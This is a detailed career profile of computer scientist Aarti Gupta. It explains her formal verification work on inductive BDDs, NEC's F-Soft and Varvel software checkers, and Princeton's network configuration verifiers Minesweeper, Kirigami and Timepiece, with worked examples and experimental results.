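# Aarti Gupta: a career in formal verification at Carnegie Mellon, NEC Labs and Princeton

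## Education and the Carnegie Mellon thesis: proving circuits correct at every size

Aarti Gupta is a computer scientist who works on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that hardware, a program or a network meets its stated requirements. She received her doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 1994, spent two decades in industrial research at NEC Labs America, and has been a full professor at Princeton University since January 2015. She first worked on circuits, and later also on software and computer networks.

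### What proof adds to testing

Engineers mostly check a circuit design by simulation, feeding some inputs to a model of the circuit and comparing the outputs with what they expected. But an adder for two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible input pairs, roughly $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, so engineers can test only a negligible fraction of them. In slides on its practice, IBM (2013) described simulation as scalable to huge designs but "never complete", and formal verification as exhaustive but limited to designs of moderate size.

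Proving a system correct requires a specification, which is a precise statement, usually in logic, of what the system must or must not do. For the adder, it could be "the output equals the sum of the two inputs". Verification either proves that the circuit meets the specification or finds a case where it does not.

Much of the automatic work of the early 1990s relied on the binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that represents a true/false function. To evaluate the function, a program starts at the top, tests one variable at each node, follows the branch for 0 or 1, and reads the answer from the leaf it reaches. For "a and b", the top node tests a; its 0 branch goes to the leaf 0, and its 1 branch goes to a node that tests b. Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, explains the version that made these graphs useful. Every path tests the variables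 in the same order, and a program merges duplicate nodes and deletes any test whose two branches lead to the same place. The graph is then canonical, meaning that two formulas for the same function have identical graphs. A program can therefore check whether two circuits agree on all inputs by comparing their graphs, and a tautology (a formula that is always true) reduces to the single leaf 1.

The drawback is the graph's size, which can depend heavily on the order of the variables. Bryant's example is the function $a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_nb_n$, where products mean "and" and sums mean "or". If the order alternates between the a's and b's, the graph needs $2n$ nodes. If all the a's come first, it needs $2(2^n - 1)$. For n = 20, the alternating order needs 40 nodes and the other about two million. For the middle output bits of a multiplier, the graph grows exponentially under every order.

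A SAT solver takes the same kind of formula and searches for an assignment of true and false that makes it true, or determines that none exists. For "(a or b) and not a", it can set a to false and b to true. To prove two circuits equal, an engineer uses a SAT solver to look for an input on which they differ; if there is none, the circuits are equal. An SMT solver also handles numbers, arrays and other data, so it can find that 4 is the whole number between 3 and 5.

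Circuits with memory are harder to verify because their output depends on what happened earlier. Model checking automatically searches all the states a system can reach for a violation of its specification, such as a traffic controller showing green in both directions. When the check fails, as Armoni et al. note, the engineer gets a counterexample, which is a run that violates the specification. Bounded model checking, usually done with a SAT solver, limits the search to runs of at most a fixed number of steps. For example, it can show that both lights are never green within the first 20 clock ticks, but this doesn't rule out a violation at tick 21 or later. One way to rule out later violations is to find an invariant, a condition that holds in every reachable state, such as "at least one light is red". An invariant is usually proved by induction, by showing that it holds at the start and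 that every step preserves it.

### Delhi, Rensselaer, Carnegie Mellon

Gupta earned a bachelor's in electrical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology in New Delhi, a master's in computer engineering from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and a PhD in computer science from Carnegie Mellon, according to Princeton University's *Aarti Gupta Joins Computer Science Department from NEC Labs* (2015). In an interview quoted in Schultz's *Computer scientist thrives in supportive academic community* (2021), she said Carnegie Mellon was "where I truly got inspired to do research", and credited being around people who had given their whole lives to research problems.

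While still a doctoral student, she published a survey, *Formal hardware verification methods* (1992), which takes up 88 pages of the first volume of the journal *Formal Methods in System Design*. It classifies each method by the form of its specification, the form in which it describes the implementation, and its method of proof. She aimed to show relationships between approaches that look unrelated. For example, one group might prove an adder correct by hand-guided deduction in higher-order logic, and another by comparing BDDs. Both may describe the implementation as the same network of gates, but they differ in the form of their specifications and their methods of proof.

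### Two methods, each with half of what was needed

Her own research tried to combine two of the methods. She and Allan Fisher set out the core of this work in *Representation and Manipulation of Inductive Boolean Functions*, a Carnegie Mellon technical report from April 1992. Fisher, also at Carnegie Mellon, had already published on verifying synchronous and pipelined circuits by symbolic simulation.

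The first method was induction over size. Hardware tends to come in families whose members repeat the same cell, such as 8-bit and 64-bit adders. If the one-bit version is correct, and the n-bit version is correct whenever the version one bit smaller is, then every version is correct, and the length of the proof does not depend on the size of the circuit. But the user had to guide the proof, by supplying intermediate lemmas in theorem provers or the invariant in the versions based on model checking. Gupta and Fisher described the state of the art as "semi-automated proofs at best".

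Tautology checking with BDDs, by contrast, ran automatically but checked only one fixed circuit size at a time, so a proof for the 16-bit adder did not cover the 17-bit adder.

Their way to get both was to restrict the class of circuits. Write $f_i$ for the version of a function at size i, and $X_i$ for the inputs that enter at stage i. Gupta and Fisher call f *linearly inductive* if it meets three conditions:

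1. $f_1$ is a Boolean combination of the inputs $X_1$ alone.
2. For every i > 1, $f_i$ is a Boolean combination of the inputs $X_i$ and of the values that some functions take at size i − 1. Those functions must satisfy the same three conditions.
3. The combination in condition 2 is the same for every i > 1.

The carry in an ordinary adder fits this pattern, because each stage computes it by the same formula from the two new bits and the carry from the stage below.

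Condition 3 makes a finite representation possible. Gupta and Fisher store each function as a pair of graphs. The *basis BDD* is an ordinary BDD for $f_1$, and the *linear inductive BDD* covers all larger sizes. The linear inductive BDD tests only the inputs of the current stage, k. Its leaves are either the constants 0 and 1 or pointers to the graph pairs of functions at size k − 1. Following a pointer lowers the size by one, so a pointer followed from size 2 leads to a basis BDD. Because a function can point back to itself, one small graph can represent infinitely many circuits.

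Building these graphs could go on forever. A leaf may refer to a combination such as "f or g, at the size below", which becomes a new function whose own leaves may refer to further combinations. The method prevents this by giving each user-defined function its own variable and storing every combination as a BDD over those variables. Equivalent combinations then have the same BDD, and u functions have only $2^{2^u}$ distinct Boolean combinations, so the construction must end.

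### Why a loop counts as a proof

To check whether two functions are equal, the algorithm first compares their basis BDDs. If those match, it reduces the first function's inductive graph and compares its shape with the other's. If either comparison fails, the functions differ. Otherwise, they are equal provided that the leaves in corresponding positions are equal, which the algorithm checks in the same way.

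To check whether two functions are equal, Gupta and Fisher build a *comparison graph*. Each node is a pair of functions, and an arrow runs from one pair to another when the first pair's equality depends on the second's. They label a pair "False" if its functions are known to be unequal. They prove that two functions are equal at every size exactly when no path leads from their node to a "False" node.

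If a path leads to "False", the pair is unequal, because the path is a chain of dependencies that ends in a failure. If no path does, the pair is equal at every size. The proof is by ordinary induction on size, though nobody had to write down the induction hypothesis. A path may return to a pair still under examination, but the argument is not circular, because every arrow lowers the size by one. Around a cycle of c arrows, equality at size k depends on equality at size k − c. The chain eventually reaches size 1, where the algorithm has already compared the basis BDDs of every pair on the cycle.

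Parity makes a small illustration. The parity of n bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Define it once with exclusive-or (⊕, true when exactly one of its two arguments is true):

$$p_1 = x_1, \qquad p_n = x_n \oplus p_{n-1}$$

and once by cases:

$$q_1 = x_1, \qquad q_n = \text{if } x_n \text{ then not } q_{n-1} \text{ else } q_{n-1}$$

The check of (p, q) runs as follows.

- Both basis BDDs represent $x_1$, so they match. Both inductive graphs test the current input once. On 0 they lead to p and q, on 1 to "not p" and "not q".
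- The 0 leaves give the pair (p, q) again, an arrow from the node to itself. The 1 leaves give a new pair, (not p, not q).
- For the new pair, both basis BDDs represent "not $x_1$". On 0 the graphs lead back to (not p, not q), and on 1 to (p, q).

The finished comparison graph has two nodes and four arrows, all on cycles, and no "False" node, so the two definitions agree for every n.

If the "else" case mistakenly returns the constant 1, the 0 leaves pair p with the constant 1, and their basis BDDs differ because $x_1$ is not always 1. The resulting "False" node is one arrow from the start, so the circuits differ at size 2. The user also gets a counterexample, in which both inputs are 0 and the faulty circuit outputs 1 instead of the correct parity, 0.

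### The cost

Gupta and Fisher put the number of distinct linearly inductive functions at no more than $2^{2^{m+n}}$, where m is the number of inputs at the first stage and n is the number at each later stage. The graph for size 2 has up to $2^n$ leaves, and each leaf can hold any of the $2^{2^m}$ functions of the first-stage inputs. The limit is $2^{16}$, or 65,536, for m = n = 2 and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for m = n = 3.

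The figure is too low as a limit on the whole class, though. With one input per stage, the formula allows 16 functions, but "at least one input is 1", "at least two inputs are 1", and so on form an infinite series of functions that are all linearly inductive. The argument counts only the forms that functions can take at size 2, where "at least three" and "at least four" are both constantly 0. These two functions first differ at size 3. In *Decision Procedures for Inductive Boolean Functions Based on Alternating Automata*, Ayari, Basin and Klaedtke (2000) later proved that, leaving aside the empty string, the linearly inductive functions correspond to the regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. There are infinitely many regular languages, and so infinitely many linearly inductive functions.

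The method still terminates, because termination depends on the number of functions the user defines. With u functions, a comparison graph has at most on the order of $2^{2^{u+1}}$ nodes. Gupta and Fisher write that the number explored in practice "will be much less", since most combinations never come up and some equalities follow from others already known. The parity example is only a toy, but it supports this claim. Its two functions allow 256 pairs, and the check visited two. In a larger example with six functions that refer to one another, the algorithm finds three pairs of equal functions and keeps one from each pair.

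They had a better argument for practical use, which applies even to an engineer who cares about only one circuit size. The amount of computation their operations need does not depend on that size, while the equivalent BDD typically grows in proportion to it. The technical report gives no timings to support this argument.

### From the report to the thesis, and what others made of it

Two conference papers followed in 1993. *Parametric circuit representation using inductive boolean functions* (Gupta and Fisher, 1993) dealt with circuits that have several size parameters or several outputs, and with ways of composing them. *Representation and symbolic manipulation of linearly inductive Boolean functions* (1993) extended the idea to circuits with memory, which the same pair of graphs can describe if i counts clock ticks instead of bits. Both abstracts mention preliminary results but give no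 figures.

A year later, Gupta and Fisher (1994) showed in *Tradeoffs in canonical sequential function representations* that their graphs correspond to the smallest deterministic automaton that reads the input string backwards. For several datapath circuits, the parts of a chip that move and transform data, this automaton is exponentially smaller than the usual one that reads forwards. In *Publications*, Gupta dates the thesis, *Inductive Boolean Function Manipulation: A Hardware Verification Methodology for Automatic Induction*, to October 1994.

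In *Fully Automatic Verification and Error Detection for Parameterized Iterative Sequential Circuits*, Margaria knew of only two attempts to fully automate the verification of circuits of arbitrary size, and considered Gupta and Fisher's the closer to her own. She objected that their method makes the user recast the circuit in a special inductive format that no longer mirrors the original description, so an error found in the encoded version is hard to trace back to the design. She also thought the treatment of outputs that grow with the circuit "very tricky". Margaria wrote her own specifications in a logic over strings, which stays close to the circuit's structure but has a far worse theoretical worst-case running time.

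Ayari and colleagues published timings that the abstracts lacked, including some that Gupta gave them from her own package. The test was an n-bit counter, a hard case for their method too. At 8 bits her package took 4.0 seconds and theirs took 1.0. At 10 bits the times were 81.0 and 8.2 seconds, and at 12 bits they were 15,241.5 seconds (more than four hours) and 71.7. The comparison is not quite fair, because her package used an older BDD library and built a full canonical representation, which the newer procedure does not. The times for the newer procedure also leave out a translation step done by hand. However, a slower library would increase her times by a roughly constant factor, and going from 10 bits to 12 multiplied her time by 188 and theirs by about 9. Ayari and colleagues also showed that a program can decide equality using memory polynomial in the size of the definitions, a doubly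 exponential improvement on the earlier bound. They also went further with tree-shaped circuits, for which Gupta and Fisher had defined a second, narrower class of functions.

Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck combined induction with SAT solvers to check safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, and tried the method on industrial circuit designs. For circuits less regular than those in Gupta and Fisher's class, a person or program still has to find the invariant, and language models can now do part of that job. In *Large Lemma Miners* (2025), Peled, Kroening and colleagues had language models propose invariants for mid-size open-source hardware designs and checked each proposal with a formal tool. For 84% of the problems, at least one of their prompting setups produced an inductive argument that the tool confirmed.

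## NEC Labs America: from chip verification to Varvel

After her doctorate, Gupta joined NEC Labs America in Princeton, New Jersey, a research laboratory of the Japanese electronics company NEC. She worked on hardware first. She told Hulette (2017), in *Silencing the ‘Ticking Risk’ of System Failures*, that NEC used this research in its chip-design products and licensed it to outside companies, and that she turned to software as NEC moved away from hardware. Her group's first software checker still ran on the engine the group had built for chips.

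### The engine built for chips

That engine was DiVer, later renamed VeriSol. Her thesis had relied on BDDs, but DiVer relied mainly on SAT solvers. *SAT-Based Scalable Formal Verification Solutions* (Ganai and Gupta, 2007) attributes this choice to the limits of BDD methods, which mostly could not handle designs with more than a few hundred state-holding elements. The part of a chip that one designer works on is larger than that.

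A naive bounded model check of a chip copies every bit of the chip's memory at every step. One of Ganai and Gupta's test models has 12 address bits and 32-bit words, so its memory holds 131,072 bits. Ganai and Gupta leave out the memory's contents and instead add constraints that require each read to return the value most recently written to the same address. The solver has to compare each read with every earlier write, so the constraints grow with the square of the number of steps, but they barely grow with the number of words.

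NEC's central research laboratories in Tokyo packaged the technology for users. It powered the property checker in CyberWorkBench, NEC's environment for generating circuit designs from descriptions of their behaviour. By 2006 VeriSol had been in industrial use for four years.

### F-Soft: a program treated as a circuit

Gupta led the Systems Analysis and Verification Department. *Scalable and precise program analysis at NEC* is a short overview of the department's tools by Gupta and department members Gogul Balakrishnan, Malay Ganai, Franjo Ivančić, Vineet Kahlon, Weihong Li, Naoto Maeda, Nadia Papakonstantinou, Sriram Sankaranarayanan, Nishant Sinha and Chao Wang.

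Their platform for checking C programs was F-Soft, which Ivančić, Yang and colleagues (2005), in *F-Soft*, describe. The idea is to turn the program into something DiVer can already check. Take this fragment:

```c
int *p = malloc(sizeof(int));
if (n > 0)
    *p = n;
```

The call to `malloc` returns the address of a block of memory, or a null pointer if it cannot supply one. This code never checks for a null pointer, and writing through one usually crashes the program. F-Soft's method would find the error as follows.

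1. It divides the code into basic blocks, which are stretches with no branching inside, and draws a control-flow graph showing which block can follow which. Block 0 requests the memory and tests n. If n is positive, block 1 tests whether p is null. If p is null, block 4 signals an error, and otherwise block 2 does the write. Block 3 is the normal end.
2. It numbers the blocks in binary. Five blocks need three bits, and n blocks need $\log_2 n$ bits, rounded up. These bits are the *program counter*, which records where the program is.
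3. It writes Boolean formulas for one step. Some describe control ("if the counter is 0 and n is positive, the next counter is 1"), and others describe how each block changes the bits of the variables. The program is now a circuit with memory, whose registers are the counter and the variables.
4. DiVer asks a SAT solver whether the counter can reach 4 within a fixed number of steps. It can, in two: n is 1, `malloc` returns null, and the run visits blocks 0, 1 and 4.

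F-Soft then generates an executable test program, so that the programmer can watch the failure in an ordinary debugger.

A loop needs no special treatment, since it is only an arrow back to an earlier block. This was one of the main differences from CBMC, the closest rival, which also translated C into formulas for a SAT solver. Ivančić and colleagues, who built F-Soft, wrote in 2005 that CBMC had to unwind every loop up to some bound and copy each function's body into every place that called it, and that it could not handle recursive functions. F-Soft needed neither the unwinding nor the copying, and it handled recursion up to a fixed depth by including a small call stack in the model. DiVer could also apply unbounded methods to the same model to prove a property for runs of any length. In the team's controlled experiments, stepping through the program block by block was typically 25% faster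 than stepping statement by statement, as CBMC did.

### Smaller models, and a device driver

A C integer typically takes 32 bits, but many variables never use most of them. A counter that stays between 0 and 100 needs only seven. F-Soft computed such ranges by solving a linear program of inequalities between the variables' possible values. On a set of examples that included a network protocol and an aircraft traffic alert system, this cut the number of state bits by 60% on average. A further analysis, which found ranges that hold only for runs up to the length being checked, reduced the number by an additional 53%. If that second figure applies to the bits that remained, the final models had fewer than a fifth of the original bits.

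Ranges that hold only for short runs cannot support a proof about longer ones. All the examples were programs dominated by branching, and code that does heavy arithmetic on large numbers would probably shrink less.

The team also adapted the SAT solver to software. In a Linux implementation of the Point-to-Point Protocol, used for direct network links, the solver had to search 119 steps deep to find a known mismatch with the protocol's specification. The team gave each block of code its own bit instead of a binary number, so the solver could choose a program location in one decision, which made the search clearly faster.

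The largest case study in the 2005 paper was a serial-port driver for Windows NT, about 32,000 lines long. F-Soft checked whether the driver always alternated between acquiring and releasing its lock. It used predicate abstraction, which discards the values of the variables and tracks only whether selected conditions, such as "the lock is held", are true. The abstract model allows everything the real program can do, and some things the program can't. If the property holds in the model, it therefore holds in the program, but a counterexample in the model may be spurious. When one is, F-Soft adds conditions that rule it out. To reduce computation, F-Soft tracked most conditions only in the parts of the program where they mattered.

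F-Soft proved 72 of the driver's 93 relevant functions correct in about two hours and found no bugs. Ivančić and colleagues do not explain why F-Soft neither proved nor refuted the other 21.

At that stage F-Soft handled only sequential programs. In *Reasoning About Threads Communicating via Locks*, Kahlon, Ivančić and Gupta studied programs with several threads running at once. They proved that an algorithm can always decide whether two threads can reach two given points at the same time if the threads interact only through locks and each releases its most recently acquired lock first. The algorithm analyses each thread separately, recording which locks the thread took after each lock it still holds, and then checks whether the two records are compatible. They also showed that without the rule on release order, no algorithm can decide the question in general, even for two threads.

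### Varvel and the unchecked pointer

NEC turned F-Soft into an in-house tool called Varvel. It starts with cheap analyses that estimate the values variables can take, and these settle roughly 70–90% of the automatically inserted checks before the SAT solver runs at all. Even so, as Maeda, Ivancic and colleagues (2014), in *Scope Bounding with Automated Specification Inference for Scalable Software Model Checking*, explain, analysing a large program as a whole remained out of reach. (The document is a patent, filed in 2011, with Gupta among the inventors.)

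Varvel therefore takes each function in turn as a starting point. Starting near the top of the program can still produce a huge model, because the function calls others, which call more. Starting further down can cause false alarms, because Varvel has to assume that the function's inputs can be anything, including values that no caller ever passes.

The team's answer was DC2, short for "depth cut-off and design constraint generation". Ivancic, Balakrishnan and colleagues, in *DC2*, list its three parts: inferring conditions that should hold when a function starts and ends, replacing distant functions with simple stand-ins, and correcting the inferred conditions when a user marks an alarm as false. A small function shows how they fit together:

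```c
void store(int *q, int v) {
    if (v > 0)
        *q = v;
}
```

If Varvel starts from `store` and has no information about the callers, it reports a crash when q is null and v is 1. If every caller checks its pointer first, the report is a false alarm.

DC2's inference component, SpecTackle, detects that `store` writes through `q` without checking it. It carries the condition "`q` is not null" back to the start of the function, where it becomes a precondition. Varvel assumes this precondition when it analyses `store`, so the false alarm disappears. When Varvel analyses a function that calls `store`, it checks the precondition at the call. If the caller passes on the result of `malloc` without checking it, the warning now appears in the caller, where the programmer should fix the mistake.

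The depth cut-off keeps the caller's model small. At depth 1, Varvel models the starting function and the functions it calls directly. It replaces each deeper function with a stub that changes only the variables the real function might change and keeps a few important effects, such as freeing memory or ending the program. SpecTackle's conditions still apply where the stubbed functions are called, so Varvel can catch a null pointer being passed to code it has not modelled.

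SpecTackle is crude by design because it has to cover the whole program quickly. The exact precondition for `store` is "if v is positive, q is not null", but SpecTackle drops the "if" and requires a valid pointer every time. A caller that passes a null pointer with v = 0 is therefore harmless but triggers a warning. If a user marks the warning as false, DC2 analyses the counterexample and refines the precondition, which here would restore the "if". If `store` had tested q itself before writing, SpecTackle would have matched that test with the condition and imposed no precondition on callers.

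Maeda and colleagues intended Varvel to run daily or weekly on code under development. A database stores the results and the users' verdicts. If the analysis of a function runs out of time, the next run can use a smaller depth or model less memory. If it finishes quickly but leaves some checks resting on assumptions, the next run can widen the scope. Earlier methods of this kind only widened their scope. Varvel can also skip a function if neither the code nor the preconditions within its scope have changed.

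### Missed bugs and found bugs

A tool built this way no longer proves a program correct. It can miss a bug that lies beyond the cut-off or needs more recursion than the limit allows. A wrong precondition can also hide a bug. For example, if Varvel assumes that q is never null while it analyses `store`, and then runs out of time on the one caller that passes null, it gives no warning.

Maeda and colleagues concede both points. They reply that the tool still finds useful bugs despite its limits. For the preconditions, they rely on the checks at the callers. A wrong assumption can cause Varvel to miss bugs, but they "found this not to be a problem in practice". They give no measurement, and it would be hard to get one without knowing which bugs Varvel missed.

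Their experiment is better evidence. They ran Varvel with and without DC2 on parts of three open-source programs and two NEC products, with a depth of 1 and a limit of 800 seconds per function. "Likely bugs" are reports that they inspected by hand and thought worth sending to the developers. The numbers in brackets are counts of bugs that span more than one function.

| Program | Functions finished in time, without DC2 | With DC2 | Likely bugs, without DC2 | With DC2 |
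|---|---|---|---|---|
| thttpd | 68% | 96% | 0 (0) | 5 (3) |
| GenericNQS | 82% | 94% | 6 (2) | 6 (2) |
| libupnp | 81% | 98% | 8 (0) | 19 (8) |
| NEC product A | 89% | 96% | 8 (1) | 11 (6) |
| NEC product B | 88% | 91% | 14 (3) | 22 (9) |

With DC2, the number of likely bugs Varvel found across the five programs rose from 36 to 63, and the number spanning several functions rose from 6 to 28. Varvel also missed bugs without DC2, often because it ran out of time. Deliberately giving up some coverage is worthwhile if the analysis would otherwise lose more by timing out. How much to give up depends on the program. In preliminary runs on libupnp, depth 1 found more bugs than depth 0, but at depths 2 and 3 the models became too large for more of the functions.

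The results provide less evidence about false alarms, which DC2 was also supposed to reduce. The patent doesn't give the number of false alarms with and without DC2, or the number of reports that developers confirmed.

One of the new bugs was in libupnp, a library that lets devices on a local network find and control one another. One of its routines should set the variable `root_path`, or jump to an error handler and return an error code if a step fails. But an early step sets that code to 0, meaning success, and if a later attempt to create a string fails, the routine jumps to the handler without changing the code. Because the returned code indicates success, the caller passes the uninitialised `root_path` to another function, which requires a valid pointer. Varvel found this bug only with DC2, even though the function whose failure triggers it lay beyond the cut-off.

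### In use at NEC

NEC had version 1.0 of Varvel by 2007. It checked C programs for four types of runtime error, and users who wanted fewer false alarms had to write conditions on a function's inputs by hand. Specialists inside the NEC Group ran it as a checking service and had tried it on several projects. Gupta, however, told Hulette that NEC had deployed Varvel since 2010. Most likely, NEC was still trying it out in 2007 and began using it regularly in 2010, though neither account describes what changed in between.

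She also said that NEC had applied Varvel successfully to more than a hundred software projects, some with millions of lines of code. These are her own figures, but the team's journal article is consistent with them. *Scalable and scope-bounded software verification in Varvel* (Ivančić, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) refers to "numerous large software projects" and to support for C++ as well as C. Applying Varvel to a project of that size means searching for bugs one part at a time. In the abstract of *Software Verification*, a talk from her NEC years, Gupta describes this "modular methodology" as finding complex bugs in million-line projects.

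### Service and honours

Gupta also became an associate editor of *Formal Methods in System Design* in 2005 and held the same post at *ACM Transactions on Design Automation of Electronic Systems* from 2008 to 2012. She co-chaired the conference on Formal Methods in Computer Aided Design (FMCAD) in 2006, the International Conference on Computer Aided Verification (CAV) in 2008 and the workshop on Satisfiability Modulo Theories (SMT) in 2010.

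At FMCAD in 2007 she moderated a panel on formal verification as a business. The panellists came from chip makers, such as Nvidia and Freescale, and from companies that sold design tools, such as Cadence and Jasper. The slides of Gupta (2007), in *Formal Verification*, list her questions for the panel, including who used the technology, what held those users back, and how managers could work out the return on their investment.

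NEC gave her its Technology Commercialization Award in 2005, 2006 and 2012, according to Princeton University's *Aarti Gupta*. The profile does not link the awards to products, but the dates suggest that the first two were for the chip-verification engine and the last was for Varvel. In December 2017, nearly three years after she had left for Princeton, the Association for Computing Machinery made her a fellow, its highest grade of membership, along with 53 others. The citation, reported in Hulette's *Aarti Gupta named ACM Fellow* (2017), honours her contributions to system analysis and verification techniques and "their transfer to industrial practice".

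## Princeton from 2015: networks, hardware and a research group

Gupta became a full professor of computer science at Princeton on 1 January 2015. When Princeton announced the appointment, her new colleague David Walker said that many analysis techniques work on programs of up to tens of thousands of lines, but that before F-Soft he "just wouldn't have thought it would be possible" to analyse programs with millions.

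At NEC, Gupta had enjoyed working with graduate student interns. She told Hulette that a university let her mentor students "in a more complete way" and teach undergraduates too. At Princeton she also began to verify computer networks, a new subject for her, with Walker and Jennifer Rexford. She told Schultz that her colleagues there were solving problems in fields she had not worked in before.

### Router configurations as a formula

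Routers pass data across a network towards its destination. In the control plane, they exchange messages to choose the routes. Each router tells its neighbours which destinations it can reach, compares the routes it receives, keeps the best one and passes it on. Operators control these choices with configuration files, which state which routes each router should accept, prefer and announce. In her lecture slides *Formal Verification of Distributed Network Control Planes* (2022), Gupta describes the configuration as a distributed program in a vendor-specific, assembly-like language, thousands of lines long. A mistake in one file can cut off machines elsewhere, perhaps only after a link fails or an outside network sends an unusual message.

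Gupta's first major tool for this problem was Minesweeper, which Beckett, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification*, present. Her co-authors were Ryan Beckett, then at Princeton, Ratul Mahajan of Microsoft Research, and Walker. Minesweeper translates configuration files into a logical formula whose solutions are the network's stable states. In a stable state, no router would do better by switching to another route on offer. Alberdingk Thijm, Beckett and colleagues, in *Kirigami, the Verifiable Art of Network Cutting*, write the condition for a router v like this:

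$$L(v) = \text{init}(v) \oplus \bigoplus_{u \to v} \text{trans}(uv, L(u))$$

Here L(v) is the route that v settles on, and init(v) is the route it starts with. The function trans describes how a route changes on its way from a neighbour u to v, and ⊕ picks the better of two routes.

Take three routers in a line, A – B – C, with the destination at A. A route is just a number of hops, fewer hops are better, and ∞ means no route. The conditions are:

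$$a = \min(0,\ b+1), \qquad b = \min(a+1,\ c+1), \qquad c = b+1$$

The only solution is a = 0, b = 1, c = 2. To check that C can reach A within two hops, the tool adds the constraint c > 2 and runs an SMT solver. The solver finds no solution, so the property holds. If a configuration mistake makes B drop every message from A, the term a + 1 disappears, leaving b = c + 1 and c = b + 1. No finite numbers satisfy both, so B and C have no route, and the solver returns this state as a counterexample.

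The formula can also include unknowns for what an outside network might announce or whether a link is working, so a single query covers every case. Beckett and colleagues checked four properties of 152 real networks belonging to a large cloud provider and found 120 violations, some of them potentially serious security vulnerabilities.

Large networks are hard to check this way because each router adds unknowns, and its condition refers to its neighbours' routes, which depend on their neighbours' routes in turn. In tests by Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues, checking a single formula took 0.03 seconds for a network of 20 routers, 1.4 seconds for 80 and 1,833.7 seconds for 320. Going from 80 to 320 routers increased the time about 1,300-fold, and an industrial data centre can have 10,000 or more. One earlier method used symmetry to shrink the network before checking it, but a failed link breaks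 the symmetry.

### Cutting the network into parts

Timothy Alberdingk Thijm, Gupta's doctoral student, developed a different solution with her, Beckett and Walker. Their tool Kirigami cuts the network into parts and checks each one separately. The user chooses where to cut and states exactly which route crosses each cut. These statements form the *interface* between the parts.

In the example, the user might cut between B and C and state that B has a route of 1 hop and C a route of 2. Kirigami then makes two checks:

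- For the part with A and B, it assumes that C has 2 hops. Then b = min(0 + 1, 2 + 1) = 1, as the interface requires.
- For the part with C, it assumes that B has 1 hop. Then c = 2, which matches the interface and meets the two-hop limit.

Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues prove that if every part passes, the property holds for the whole network. They also prove that a correct interface always exists, because the user can write down the stable routes.

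If the user wrongly gives B a route of 2 hops, the first check fails and the solver reports that B's route has 1 hop. A fault in the network can make the same check fail. If B drops A's messages, its best offer is the assumed route through C, so b = 3 instead of 1. The user has to work out whether the interface or the configuration is wrong. But when B drops A's messages, C's part still passes, so the user knows to look at the part with A and B and needs to recheck only that part after fixing the bug.

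Many of the experiments used fat trees, a common data-centre layout in which groups of switches, called pods, connect through a shared core. On one set of these networks, making each pod a separate part cut the solver's time from 90 minutes to under 2 seconds. Making each router a separate part cut it to around 10 milliseconds. Total running time fell much less, from over two hours to under 15 minutes for the largest networks, because Kirigami still has to divide the network and translate the parts into formulas. On randomly generated networks, checking the whole network as a single formula exceeded a two-hour limit at 256 routers, while checking each router separately took 37 minutes for 4,096 routers.

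These times leave out the work of writing the interfaces. In the experiments, a script wrote them, mostly by computing shortest paths. That is easy in a regular, artificial network, but an operator would have to know every route across every cut before Kirigami could check anything. The interfaces are also brittle, so if a configuration change lengthens a path by one hop, the check fails even though every machine is still reachable. The paper won the best paper award at the 2022 International Conference on Network Protocols, according to a publication list on Microsoft's *Distributed AI Platform for the 6G RAN*.

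### Why the interfaces needed a clock

An operator would rather write "C has some route" than give the route's exact length. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (Alberdingk Thijm, Beckett and colleagues, 2023) describes Timepiece, a tool the same four researchers designed to allow this. They found that the obvious approach, which lets each interface describe a set of routes and checks every router against its neighbours' interfaces, can "prove" false statements.

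The problem appears with the three routers if each route has a preference number that outranks its hop count, as in real routing protocols. A's route has preference 100, and B and C pass the number on unchanged. If the user wrongly states that B and C both hold routes with preference 200, both routers pass the check. B receives 100 from A and, by assumption, 200 from C, so it picks 200. C likewise receives 200 from B. The user could conclude that neither router uses A's route, when both do. Each false statement justifies the other, even though no router ever created a route with preference 200. Kirigami avoids this because its exact routes include the hop count. A route that travels from B to C and back has gained two hops, so it can't be the one that B started with.

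Timepiece breaks the circle by adding time. In its model, all routers exchange messages in lockstep, and the interface states which routes each router may hold at each step. For every router, the solver checks three things:

1. The interface allows the route that the router starts with at time 0.
2. Whatever allowed routes its neighbours hold at time t, the route it chooses at time t + 1 is also allowed.
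3. Every allowed route meets the property the user wants to prove.

The interface is therefore an invariant, proved by induction on time. The false statement about preference 200 fails at time 0, when B and C have no routes. The user might change it to "preference 200 or no route", but then it fails at time 1, because C may have no route to offer at time 0, so B takes A's route, with preference 100.

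A correct interface for the example could specify that A always has a route, B has one from time 1 onwards and C has one from time 2 onwards. This is enough to prove that C eventually gets a route, without specifying the route's length. If the user sets C's time to 1 instead of 2, the solver returns a counterexample in which B still has no route at time 0.

Unlike the routers in the model, real routers do not work in lockstep. If a network has only one possible stable state, as many do, the model captures it. Otherwise, the model covers only one possible order in which messages arrive. Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues show how to allow for limited delays, though the interfaces may become more complicated.

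They compared Timepiece with a single formula in the style of Minesweeper on fat trees of up to 2,000 routers, with a two-hour limit. In the harder tests, the destination could be any of the switches at the edge of the network:

| Property | Smallest network on which the single formula ran out of time | Timepiece on 2,000 routers |
|---|---|---|
| Every router gets a route | 80 routers | 5.5 minutes |
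| Every router gets a route of at most four hops | 20 routers | about 66 minutes |
| Every router gets a route, although routes may not pass down through a pod and up again | 180 routers | out of time (from 1,620 routers) |
| Every router gets an internal route that an outsider cannot hijack | 20 routers | at most 36.6 minutes |

For the simplest property with one fixed destination, Timepiece was slightly slower than the single formula. Timepiece ran on 96 processor cores and the single formula could use only one, but the extra cores don't explain Timepiece's advantage in other tests. With a fixed destination, it checked the hijacking property on 2,000 routers in 2.37 minutes, which is less than four hours of processor time even if all 96 cores were busy throughout. The single formula was unfinished after two hours on a network one twenty-fifth the size. A stronger reason for caution is that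 the comparison used a reimplementation of Minesweeper's approach. The original tool might have got further, because it had optimisations that cut its running time by a factor of more than 460 on large networks.

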